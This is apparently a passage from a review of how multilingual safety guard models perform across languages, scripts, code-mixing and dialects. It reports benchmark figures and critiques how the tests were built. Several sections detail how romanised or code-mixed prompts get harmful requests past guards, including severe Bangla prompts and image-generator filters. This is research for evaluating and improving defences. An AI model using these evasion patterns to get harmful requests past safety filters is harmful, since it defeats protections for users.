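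Absolute scores also differ between papers. The scores that Yang and colleagues published for Llama Guard 3 on the non-English part of MultiJail convert to a recall of about 62 percent, compared with 46 percent in the other paper. Differences in the instructions given to the guard or in the selection of prompts might explain this. Subtracting a multilingual score in one paper from an English score in the other therefore doesn't reliably measure the language gap.

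These tests offer weaker evidence for sub-Saharan African languages than for Hindi. Aegis-Defensive's F1 is also lower in Bangla and Swahili, but that score combines the two languages. Work on new guards often gives little coverage to South Asian and sub-Saharan African languages too. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes choosing 25 languages to represent many families, but those it names include only Swahili from sub-Saharan Africa and none from South Asia.

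### Rules taken from regional law

Most guards apply the same list of harms in every country. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, BabelSafe, instead takes its rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, including the EU AI Act, Chinese measures on labelling AI-generated content and Turkey's draft AI bill. It has 13 language settings, counting French and Canadian French separately. These include Arabic and Turkish but no South Asian or sub-Saharan African language.

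GPT-5 extracted rules from each document, article by article and in the original language, from 10 for Turkish to 157 for Chinese. Language models then wrote requests that each break a rule and reworded them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. Zhao and colleagues call the original requests seed queries and the reworded ones refined queries. The models also wrote safe requests that mention the same subjects. Besides familiar harmful content, the rules cover how companies run AI systems, so a request for help in bypassing required monitoring counts as unsafe.

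Five language models checked each text against its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept a text only if at least four agreed on the label. The resulting benchmark has 31,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples. Results for seven of the 11 existing guards, in percent, were:

| Guard | Recall, seed | False positives, seed | Recall, refined | False positives, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
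| Llama Guard 4 | 30 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 59 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| PolyGuard | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 misses 97 percent of the unsafe refined queries and Qwen3Guard-8B misses 96 percent, so at least 93 percent must get past both. This overlap between two suppliers' guards follows from the miss rates alone, although no one has compared their verdicts on individual queries.

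But language is probably not the main reason for the low scores. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the rule that each query might break, because that guard can take a written policy as input. The other existing guards applied their own policies, which may have no rule about AI monitoring or labelling. OpenAI's service scored 1 percent on the seed queries across all 13 settings, including English, but about 50 percent on MultiJail. A guard that couldn't read the languages would have done badly on both.

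Zhao and colleagues also tested how much stating the rule helps. They withheld a tenth of the rules while training their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, then tested it on queries about those rules. Supplying the missing rule raised recall from 65 to 77 percent on seed queries and from 56 to 72 percent on refined ones, and false positives fell for both. The languages were the same with and without the rule, so the gain came from supplying the rule.

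BabelGuard-7B shows no advantage for English in its scores by language. Its F1 on seed queries is 0.96 in English and ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 across all settings. On answers, its F1 is 0.66 in English and ranges from 0.62 to 0.68. Guards therefore aren't always weaker outside English, but the developers trained this one on queries from the same benchmark in each of these languages. The result doesn't show that the same method would work for Bangla or Hausa, which have less pretraining text for language models.

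### How the tests were made

Translated tests let researchers compare a guard's performance on the same request in Hindi and in English, but translation can make the measured gap too large or too small. If translation removes the harmful meaning of an answer but the English label stays "unsafe", the test counts a miss when a guard correctly calls the translation safe. A formal, literal translation may also be easier to recognise as harmful than a message full of local slang, in which case the test overstates recall in real use.

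Developers know that translation can weaken harmful intent. Bai and colleagues therefore rechecked each translated training example and discarded those that no longer matched the intended category. But when the checker is itself a language model, it may reject correctly labelled examples that are hard for models to understand in that language, which are the ones that would reveal a weakness.

BabelSafe avoids translation errors because its queries were written directly in the target language, but language models wrote those queries and supplied the labels. Requiring four out of five models to agree removes many doubtful cases but can't remove mistakes that the models share, and Kohli's experiment with nine judges showed that language models share many. Zhao and colleagues had ten human annotators check each text in a sample of 80 per language setting. Individual annotators agreed with the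 benchmark's label 81.6 percent of the time overall and 72.6 percent on answers, which Zhao and colleagues had deliberately written to be borderline.

Labels are a problem in English as well. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an earlier version of their English guard. They attributed 19.4 percent to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1 percent to policy differences, with some errors in both groups. A miss rate of a few percent may therefore partly reflect errors in the test. Hindi's 22.2 percent is harder to dismiss, unless its translations are much worse than those for the other languages.

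Few of the messages in these sets were written by people using their own language for their own purposes. MultiJail, for example, consists of English requests translated by native speakers. A test translated from American English is unlikely to include a scam aimed at users of an Indian payment service, or an insult that is offensive only in one part of Nigeria. Guards might handle such messages better or worse than translated ones, but scores on translated text don't measure this difference.

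Nearly all the figures also come from developers presenting their own guards, who chose the comparisons, the settings and often the thresholds. Comparing their results for other developers' guards provides some check on this. Llama Guard 3's F1 on the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts is 0.72 according to Bai and colleagues, 0.69 in *YuFeng-XGuard* and 0.73 according to Zhao and colleagues. On RTP-LX, the same papers give 0.45, 0.46 and 0.64. For PolyGuard on RTP-LX, *YuFeng-XGuard* gives 0.80 and Zhao and colleagues give 0.96. The PolyGuardPrompts results are reasonably consistent, but the RTP-LX results differ enough that a score means little without details of how it was obtained.

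False alarms receive the least attention. MultiJail has no safe prompts, so a guard could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Only about a quarter of the prompts in RTP-LX are safe. On the version that Bai and colleagues used, a guard that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. That F1 is slightly higher than the 0.85 they report for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, and nearly twice Llama Guard 3's.

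## The same request in another script, in mixed language or in dialect

A Bangla speaker can type one request in Bangla script, in Latin letters or mixed with English. A paired test checks whether a guard treats these versions alike. Researchers rewrite a labelled prompt in each form and run the guard on every version. The meaning and the label stay the same, so if the guard flags one version and passes another, the written form caused the change. Comparing one set of messages in Bangla script with a different set in Latin letters can't show this, because the two sets may also differ in topic, bluntness or who wrote them. Like a translated test, a paired test works only if the rewriting preserves the meaning.

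Pairs also reveal how many verdicts change, which average miss rates can hide. Among *n* harmful prompts, let *b* be the number that the guard flags in the original form but misses in the rewritten one, and *c* the number for which the reverse happens. Then

change in miss rate = (b − c) / n

If *b* is 100 and *c* is 95 among 1,000 prompts, the miss rate rises by only half a percentage point, although the guard gave a different verdict on 195 prompts. McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

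χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is about 0.08. If changes in both directions were equally likely, it would exceed 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time. The rewriting therefore makes the guard inconsistent but not measurably more lenient.

### Bangla in three written forms

For *BanglaShield* (2026), Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues assembled 10,245 Bangla prompts from six existing datasets, including MultiJail and XSafety, and set aside 2,049 for testing. They converted each dataset's categories into four labels. "Safe" prompts are harmless. "Offensive" prompts contain insults or discriminatory remarks but don't ask for harmful help. "Harmful" and "severe" prompts ask for harmful help, at lower and higher levels of risk respectively. The test set has 698 safe prompts and 1,351 unsafe ones, which include all three other labels.

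Every prompt appears in three forms. The original is in Bangla script. A translation model produced the romanised form by rewriting the prompt in Latin letters, keeping the same words in the same order. Software produced the code-mixed form by replacing about 40 percent of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and leaving the rest in Bangla script. This design separates the effects of mixing and romanisation, but it leaves out messages that are both mixed and romanised, which people also write.

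Kabir and colleagues ran three guards on these prompts: Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and IndicGuard, a small guard for ten Indic languages including Bangla. The results, in percent, were:

| Guard | Misses, Bangla script | Misses, romanised | Misses, code-mixed | False positives, Bangla script | False positives, romanised | False positives, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
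| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 60.4 | 35.2 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 62.9 | 32.3 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Romanising Bangla prompts roughly doubles the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Of the unsafe prompts that each guard caught in Bangla script, at least 41 percent got past PolyGuard in Latin letters and at least 47 percent got past IndicGuard. The true shares are higher if the guards also caught some prompts in Latin letters that they had missed in Bangla script. The two guards' miss rates also imply that at least 23 percent of the romanised unsafe prompts got past both.

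Llama Guard 3 seems to do better on romanised text than on Bangla script because it flagged more prompts, both safe and unsafe. It caught about 74 more unsafe prompts, but it also wrongly flagged about 131 more safe ones. IndicGuard flagged fewer of both on romanised text.

Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall makes the guards easier to compare, since a guard that flagged prompts at random would score about zero. With romanisation, this difference falls from 42 points to 28 for Llama Guard 3, from 65 to 34 for PolyGuard and from 59 to 32 for IndicGuard. All three guards therefore become worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though only two of them miss more harmful prompts. Code-mixing lowers the difference by no more than 3 points for any guard.

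The false-positive rates are based on 698 safe prompts, 576 of which are negative product reviews that Kabir and colleagues turned into customer-service questions using fixed templates. Llama Guard 3's rate of 19.8 percent therefore mostly reflects how it handles complaints to online shops, and its rate on ordinary romanised conversation could be quite different.

### Offensive and severe prompts

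The miss rates count 314 offensive prompts as unsafe, although Kabir and colleagues think that an assistant should normally give these a useful answer. A guard that lets one through may be doing what the operator wants. Leaving these prompts out gives the following miss rates for the harmful and severe ones, in percent:

| Guard | Bangla script | Romanised | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 52 | 46 | 56 |
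| PolyGuard | 31 | 57 | 33 |
| IndicGuard | 28 | 61 | 31 |

The rates are slightly lower, but the pattern is the same, so the disputed label doesn't explain the effect of romanisation.

The effect is largest on the severe prompts. PolyGuard misses 16.2 percent of them in Bangla script and 44.5 percent when they are romanised. IndicGuard's miss rate rises from 16.4 to 51.5 percent. Llama Guard 3 misses about 37 percent in both scripts, so its extra flags on romanised text don't help it catch severe prompts.

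### General language models as classifiers

Some operators ask a general language model to judge prompts instead of using a dedicated guard. Kabir and colleagues tried this with six models. On average, the models mislabelled 47.0 percent of the unsafe prompts as safe when they were written in Bangla script, 63.4 percent when they were romanised and 49.1 percent when they were code-mixed.

The averages combine very different results across models. The change of script hardly affected Google's Gemma 4 31B, which missed 47.4 percent in Bangla script and 49.1 percent romanised. The miss rate of Cohere's Command A+ rose from 49.2 to 87.8 percent. TigerLLM's rose from 47.6 to 67.4 percent even though it was built for Bangla, so specialising in a language evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can handle it in Latin letters.

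*BanglaShield* opens with an illustrative example, a severe prompt that all six models flag in Bangla script but five classify as safe in code-mixed form. Such widespread failure is unlikely to be typical, since code-mixing raises the average miss rate by only 2.1 points across the whole test.

### What gets through to the user

A missed prompt does harm only if the language model behind the guard helps with it. Kabir and colleagues therefore had the same six models answer the unsafe prompts. They calculated how often each model would still have given harmful help if a guard had blocked the prompts it flagged. Without a guard, the models complied with an average of 35.8 percent of the harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script and 34.0 percent of the romanised ones. With PolyGuard, the averages were 19.6 and 22.5 percent.

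PolyGuard missed almost twice as many prompts when they were romanised, but harmful answers rose by only 3 points, partly because some models handled romanised Bangla badly themselves. Command A+ complied with 32.0 percent of the prompts in Bangla script but 17.8 percent of the romanised ones, and it also stopped giving suitable answers to most of the offensive prompts. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that it didn't understand the text. GPT-4.1 mini's compliance rose from 44.2 to 53.0 percent. With PolyGuard in place, romanisation raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers from 20.3 to 32.4 percent and lowered Command A+'s from 20.3 to 11.5 percent.

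The same weakness in a guard can therefore matter more after an operator switches to a model that understands romanised Bangla better. The exact compliance figures are less certain than the miss rates because language models judged whether the answers complied. The two main judges agreed in only 48.2 percent of cases, and a third model settled the disagreements.

### Machine-made text

Software produced both the romanised and the code-mixed prompts, and nobody checked them by hand. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that some may be ungrammatical or unlike what people write. One of their safe prompts asks how to request help from a seller, but the code-mixed version has the English word "for" where the Bangla word for "help" should be. A similar error in a harmful prompt could remove the harmful part while the label stayed "unsafe". On the other hand, inserting English words may make a prompt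 easier for a guard trained mainly on English.

The romanised prompts keep every word, so they are less exposed to this kind of error. But they reflect one model's spelling, whereas people spell romanised Bangla in many ways. Latin letters also merge some sounds that Bangla script distinguishes, with several consonants all written as "s". Guards might do worse on real users' more varied spellings, or better if those spellings resemble web text that the guards' underlying models were trained on.

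Most of the harmful prompts came from English datasets. BanglaSafe, one of the six sources, draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, and it was the hardest for the general language models. They chose the correct label for only 9.0 percent of its prompts in Bangla script, compared with 24.1 percent for MultiJail. This measure is strict because labeling a severe prompt "harmful" counts as an error, and 88 of the 108 BanglaSafe prompts in the test are severe. Even so, a guard's score on translated prompts may not predict how well it handles local crimes and the ways local people describe them.

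A classifier can be trained to recognize these prompts. Kabir and colleagues trained their own small classifier on all three forms, and it missed at most 1 percent of the unsafe test prompts in each, though the test prompts came from the same six sources as its training data.

### Mixing another language with English

Code-mixing has a small effect in BanglaShield partly because the comparison is with ordinary Bangla, which the guards already handled poorly. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) instead compared mixed prompts with English ones. The researchers used GPT to combine the English and translated versions of MultiJail prompts, so each mixed prompt contains English and one other language. Four of the paper's five authors also wrote the 2024 benchmark of guards on multilingual toxicity.

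They treated every prompt in MultiJail as unsafe, so their F1 scores convert to approximate recall. The last column averages over prompts written entirely in one language, including English. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | English | Mixed with English | Unmixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 77 | 30 | 22 |
| DuoGuard | 83 | 55 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 91 | 69 | 46 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68 | 63 | 63 |
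| GuardReasoner | 91 | 87 | 74 |
| MrGuard | 97 | 94 | 93 |

Every guard catches fewer mixed prompts than English ones, with losses ranging from about 3 points to nearly 50. But no guard does clearly worse on mixed prompts than on the unmixed average, and several do much better. A mixed prompt contains some English, which a guard trained mainly on English can use. Mixing can therefore appear to reduce detection when the baseline is English but not when it is the other language.

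How well a guard performs in English doesn't predict how well it handles mixed-language prompts. WildGuard and GuardReasoner catch the same share of English prompts, but WildGuard misses more than twice as many mixed prompts as GuardReasoner. On XSafety, Yang and colleagues again found that all six guards had lower F1 scores on mixed prompts than on English ones. Aegis 2.0 lost 27 points and MrGuard lost about 1.

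MrGuard is the team's own guard, and neither test measures false alarms.

### Posts in English, Tamil and a mixture

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) measured false alarms, but they tested a hate-speech classifier rather than a guard. They used 3,017 posts in three versions: English, Tamil, and a mix of Tamil and English written in Latin letters. An automated process wrote the mixed posts. The team inspected 500 of the pairs and discarded about a quarter of everything it had generated, so the test may be missing the posts that were hardest to rewrite.

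The classifier gives each post a score from 0 to 1. The system allows posts that score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues chose these thresholds on English posts and kept them for the other versions. The results, in percent, were:

| | English | Tamil and English mixed | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
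| Non-hateful posts flagged | 6.9 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8 | 29.7 | 63.7 |

Mixing reduced the share of hateful posts that the system allowed, but the system also sent more than twice as many posts to reviewers and flagged more harmless ones. For example, it allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. Overall, mixing changed the system's action for 26.5 percent of posts.

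Most guards have no human reviewer to check uncertain cases. The changes in action that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues report imply that the system automatically flagged about 85 percent of hateful posts in English and about 80 percent in the mixture. If it had blocked posts scoring above 0.80 and allowed the rest, mixing would have raised its miss rate from roughly 15 percent to roughly 20 percent. The same scores can therefore lead to fewer or more misses, depending on what the operator does with uncertain cases.

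The team also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. Fewer hateful posts were allowed (0.3 percent) and fewer non-hateful ones were flagged (4.6 percent), but 35.5 percent of posts went to reviewers. The method also requires a second version of every post, and the team didn't test a way to produce one in live use.

The result also depends on the classifier. Another one, MetaHateBERT, flagged 2.9 percent of non-hateful posts before mixing and 43.6 percent after. Such errors could block many ordinary posts by people who routinely mix languages.

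### Mixed prompts that people wrote themselves

Software produced the mixed text in all three of these papers. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead collected prompts from people at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Participants looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and they could write in any language they liked. The dataset, PLACES, has about 20,500 different prompts, roughly a fifth of which switch language within a sentence.

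Rastogi and colleagues translated the non-English parts of the mixed prompts with Google Translate. They then ran both versions through ShieldGemma and through Perspective, a service that scores toxicity, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw. The verdicts, as percentages of the prompts, were:

| Verdicts | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97 | 74.10 |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13 | 5.27 |
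| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57 | 4.97 |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33 | 15.66 |

ShieldGemma's verdict differed between the English and code-mixed versions for 3.7 percent of prompts, and Perspective's for 10.2 percent. Rastogi and colleagues stress that, of the prompts each filter flagged in English, about 39 percent passed ShieldGemma when code-mixed and about 25 percent passed Perspective. They conclude that code-mixed prompts can get around safety filters.

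The changes in the other direction weaken that conclusion. Of the prompts flagged in their mixed form, 32 percent passed in English with ShieldGemma and 24 percent with Perspective. The total share of prompts flagged barely differed between versions. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5 percent in English and 4.9 percent mixed, and Perspective flagged 20.9 percent and 20.6 percent. If the comparison included all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts, McNemar's statistic is about 3.2 for ShieldGemma and 0.3 for Perspective, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Mixing changed individual verdicts, but these figures are weak evidence that it made either filter more lenient overall.

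It's also unclear which verdict was right in each case. The participants judged the pictures, and the organisers had encouraged them to write prompts that looked harmless as text. In one example, a filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" but passed it once the Hausa word was translated as "rope". The English verdict seems correct, and the flag on the mixed version seems to be a false alarm. Google Translate may have changed the meaning of other prompts.

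PLACES is closer to real writing than the machine-made tests, but its texts are short picture descriptions. People often write longer requests to chatbots and say more openly what they want, so mixing languages might affect how a guard model classifies those requests differently.

### Moroccan Arabic

Dialects are harder to test in pairs, because changing the dialect changes words and grammar as well as spelling. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (Assoudi, 2025) used a single set of online comments in Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. It compared the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with moderation instructions, and a classifier from Typica.ai. Assoudi founded Typica.ai, so these results come from a competitor of the other three companies, and Typica.ai also supplied some of the test labels.

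The evaluation covered 630 comments, about half of them toxic. His recall figures, with false-positive rates calculated from his other scores, are as follows in percent:

| System | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typica.ai | 81 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 47 | 16 |
| Mistral | 47 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 65 |

OpenAI's and Mistral's services each missed about 53 percent of the toxic comments. The share that both missed could be anywhere from 6 to 53 percent, because Assoudi reports their scores separately and gives only one example of an insult that both let through. Claude 3 Haiku caught nearly all the toxic comments but also flagged most of the harmless ones. It is a general model from March 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current systems.

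There is no Standard Arabic or English version of the comments, so the test can't show how much of the problem comes from the dialect. The comments include sarcasm and indirect insults, which are hard to detect in any language. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on an English collection that focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. An earlier version of OpenAI's service missed 53 percent of the hateful posts in that collection too. The two tests use different texts and definitions, but the English result makes it risky to blame Darija for all the misses in Assoudi's results.

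Assoudi also removed comments written mostly in Latin letters and deleted Latin characters from the rest. Moroccans often mix Darija with French, so his figures cover only some of the ways they write online.

Independent work on Arabic dialects has so far concentrated on how chat models respond. For example, *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports that seven language models gave unsafe replies to between 0.2 and 4.6 percent of 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects, as judged by GPT-5.2. Those low rates measure how well the models refuse, and a guard in front of them could still miss many of the same prompts. *SalamahBench* (2026), which compares Arabic language models by dialect, uses Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard to label text as safe or unsafe. If these guards miss harm in some dialects, the language models will look safer in those dialects than they are.

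### African American English and other English dialects

Research on African American English has mainly found false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all five. These systems are older than today's guards, but they show how several classifiers can share a weakness by learning it from their datasets, which already associated features of the dialect with offensiveness.

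More recent filters don't all err in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared how filters for image generators handle five English dialects and Standard American English. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than those in Standard American English. Another flagged toxic prompts 19 points more often in African American English, while a third flagged toxic dialect prompts 2 points less often.

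The same audit tested whether any unfamiliar spelling would have this effect by adding typing errors that altered the text to a similar degree. The errors didn't reproduce the gaps, which suggests that the dialects themselves were the cause. The gaps varied in size, though, and Indian English showed almost none.

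## Whether English-heavy training data is the cause

The usual explanation for these gaps is that developers train guards mainly on English. English can dominate pretraining, when a base model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text, or fine-tuning, when developers train it further on messages labelled safe or unsafe. If the fine-tuning data is the problem, translating a labelled dataset might fix it. But if the base model processes Hausa poorly, it probably needs much more Hausa text than such a dataset contains.

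Other causes are possible. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and a tokeniser built mostly on English may break words in other languages into fragments that mean little on their own. A list of harms written in English may leave out local ones, and machine translation may introduce errors into the training data. Guard models from different suppliers tend to differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't separate the causes. Experiments that change only the training data are more useful.

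### Adding languages to an English guard

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such an experiment. NVIDIA, where the researchers work, had already made an English guard by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset called Aegis 2.0. The researchers translated that dataset into eight languages and fine-tuned the same base model on the result. With later additions, their dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages. The final guard, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, had the highest recall on MultiJail in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

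Over eight sets of test results, the average F1 was 64.2 for the English guard and 84.2 for the final one, a relative improvement of 31.06 percent. A version trained on plain translations, with some filtering, had already reached 81.7, so translation brought nearly 90 percent of the gain. The F1 scores for individual languages show where it came from. In this table, "own test" means the prompts in the test portion of the team's dataset:

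| Language | Own test, English guard | Own test, translated data | RTP-LX, English guard | RTP-LX, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 86.6 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| German | 65.8 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Hindi | 59.0 | 83.5 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Thai | 58.4 | 83.3 | 43.6 | 81.2 |
| Arabic | 56.5 | 84.1 | 24.5 | 85.9 |
| Japanese | 50.0 | 85.2 | 58.4 | 91.7 |

The guard trained on translations had many more training examples than the English guard, but its English scores hardly changed, so the larger dataset didn't make it better at everything. Recall on MultiJail shows the same pattern. The English guard caught 43 percent of the harmful prompts in Arabic and 46 percent in Thai, while the guard trained on translations caught 86 and 87 percent. Both caught a little over 90 percent in English.

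The English guard was also weak in high-resource languages. It lost 20 points in German on the team's own test and did worst in Japanese, which has far more text online than Hindi or Thai.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the base Llama model as a guard, without safety fine-tuning but with the same instructions as their own guard. It averaged an F1 of 77.6 on prompts in the nine languages, compared with 63.9 for the English guard built from it. On answers, the two scored about the same, at 78.5 and 79.0. English-only fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at judging prompts in other languages. The base model could evidently process these languages fairly well, so the English guard may still have represented the harm in a Thai prompt internally but learned to flag harm only in English.

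Different labels may explain much of the large gap that remains on XSafety, where the final guard's recall is 81 percent in English and 47 to 50 percent in six other languages, including German and French. The published F1 and recall figures imply a precision of about 0.72 in English and 1 in the other six languages, so the English set must include prompts labelled safe, while every prompt in the other sets seems to be labelled unsafe. A harmless prompt that the guard correctly lets through would then count as a miss in German but not in English.

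### The same data with different base models

PolyGuard's developers ran a complementary comparison. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the same 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, so differences between the resulting guards come mainly from the base models. Their F1 scores were:

| Base model | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages |
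|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.9 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 95.7 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 71.6 |

The smallest guard matches the others in English, but its score drops about 20 points in other languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, whose languages all appear in the training data, it is only 3 points behind the best of the three. MultiJail and RTP-LX include languages that PolyGuard never saw in fine-tuning, such as Swahili. A stronger base model may therefore help most in languages without labelled examples, though Kumar and colleagues don't report the unseen languages separately. They also have no English-only version of PolyGuard, so their results don't show how much training on the other 16 languages helped.

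The number of training examples seems to matter less. Across the eight sets of results in *CultureGuard*, PolyGuard averages 83.1, about a point below a guard trained on a fifth as many examples. However, the two guards have different base models.

### Languages left out of fine-tuning

A shortage of labels probably doesn't fully explain why guards do badly in some languages, because a guard can do well in languages missing from its fine-tuning data. Joshi and colleagues varied the number of training languages and measured F1 on prompts in 17 languages. Training on English and Hindi gave an average of 79.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, but going from four languages to twelve raised it only to 85.3.

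The test included all eight languages added in that last step. Even if the whole improvement came from them, they gained only about 2 points each, so the guard could already judge German or Korean prompts nearly as well before it had seen labelled examples in those languages. But the five test languages that were never in the guard's training data were Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Base models have plenty of text in these languages, so the results may not show what would happen in Hausa.

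*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) tested languages with fewer resources. It used XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages that turns text into numerical representations. Bansal and Mishra translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages, averaged the representations for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages, which gave eight groups. They then picked 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each group. They translated Aegis 2.0 into these languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on the translations.

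The CREST paper describes its guard as supporting 100 languages, but its main test of transfer covers 11 unseen low-resource ones. The larger version's average F1 over six test sets is 86.3 in English. In the unseen languages, it ranges from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, with Hausa at 83.9 and Sinhala at 84.1.

Their most direct test of labelled data used Assamese and Sindhi. A model fine-tuned on Assamese scored 84.7 on Assamese tests, and one fine-tuned only on Hindi scored 83.9. For Sindhi, training on the language itself gave 85.6 and training on Hindi gave 86.1. Hindi labels therefore worked about as well as labels in the target language. The choice of substitute language matters somewhat, since across six Indic languages the Hindi-trained model averaged 86.3 and a Chinese-trained one 82.7.

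These averages probably overstate how well the guard separates harmful from harmless text in unseen languages. Two of the six test sets, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the scores on them. Half of the requests in JBB-Behaviors are harmless, and a guard that flagged every request would still get an F1 of 66.7. The larger version of CREST scores 78.1 on this set in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, where it does barely better than flagging everything.

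Bansal and Mishra also used machine translation for both the training data and these tests, so it is unclear how well CREST would handle text that people write themselves. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which they describe as naturally collected, the larger version's F1 was 56.8, compared with 69.4 for the smaller version. They take the weaker results on this set as a sign of the limits of translated data.

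### Ten Indic languages and six unseen ones

For Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, the aim was wide coverage of one region. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3, in its 4-billion-parameter version, on about 25,000 examples in each of ten Indic languages and English. Most of the examples were Google translations of material from the *CultureGuard* dataset. The guard's average F1 on prompts was 88. In six Indic languages that it hadn't seen in fine-tuning, its scores were:

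| Unseen language | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| Nepali | 83.9 |
| Assamese | 82.9 |
| Maithili | 80.6 |
| Sanskrit | 79.1 |
| Dogri | 76.9 |
| Konkani | 75.3 |

Bramhecha and colleagues present these scores as evidence of transfer, but they don't report how Gemma did in the six languages before fine-tuning, so the scores can't show how much the training helped. Sharing a script with a training language isn't enough to ensure a high score, since Nepali, Dogri and Konkani commonly use Devanagari, as Hindi does.

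The comparison with NVIDIA's guard, which was trained on only one of IndicGuard's ten Indic languages, Hindi, is more informative. On IndicGuard's test prompts, NVIDIA's guard scored 83.1 in Hindi and between 78.9 and 82.8 in the other nine languages, which is further evidence that training in one language carries over to related ones. IndicGuard scored higher in all ten, which Bramhecha and colleagues attribute to its specialised dataset and training.

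Most of IndicGuard's lead probably doesn't come from having labels in each language. The lead is almost as large in Hindi, where both guards had such labels (5.6 points), as in the other nine languages (6.6 points on average). Other possible causes include the different base model and the fact that the test comes from IndicGuard's own dataset.

Bramhecha and colleagues also claim that the guard never flags harmless prompts on XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms. They report 58.67 percent accuracy overall, 100 percent on safe prompts and 58.57 percent on unsafe ones. Those figures are consistent only if about one prompt in 400 was safe. The false-positive rate of 10.6 percent that Kabir and colleagues measured in Bangla script is a better guide to how often guards flag harmless prompts.

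### Fragmented words and translated examples

There is little evidence for the tokenisation account. Bansal and Mishra attribute CREST's weaker results in Icelandic to XLM-R's tokeniser, which splits the language's complex word forms into many fragments. They also suggest that languages in Latin script benefit from better token coverage. But CREST's larger version scores 85.0 in Georgian and 85.6 in Marathi, neither of which uses Latin script, and 84.0 in Afrikaans, which does. Their experiments don't change the tokeniser while keeping the rest of the model the same, so its effect is untested.

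Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of translated data by training the same base models on translations alone, on real conversations alone, and on both. The translations number 1.47 million and the real conversations 0.43 million. The results below are average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts and on a group of other multilingual tests, and recall on a collection of unsafe texts assembled by the company Patronus AI:

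| Base model and training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Other multilingual tests | Patronus AI collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Ministral, translations | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Ministral, real conversations | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
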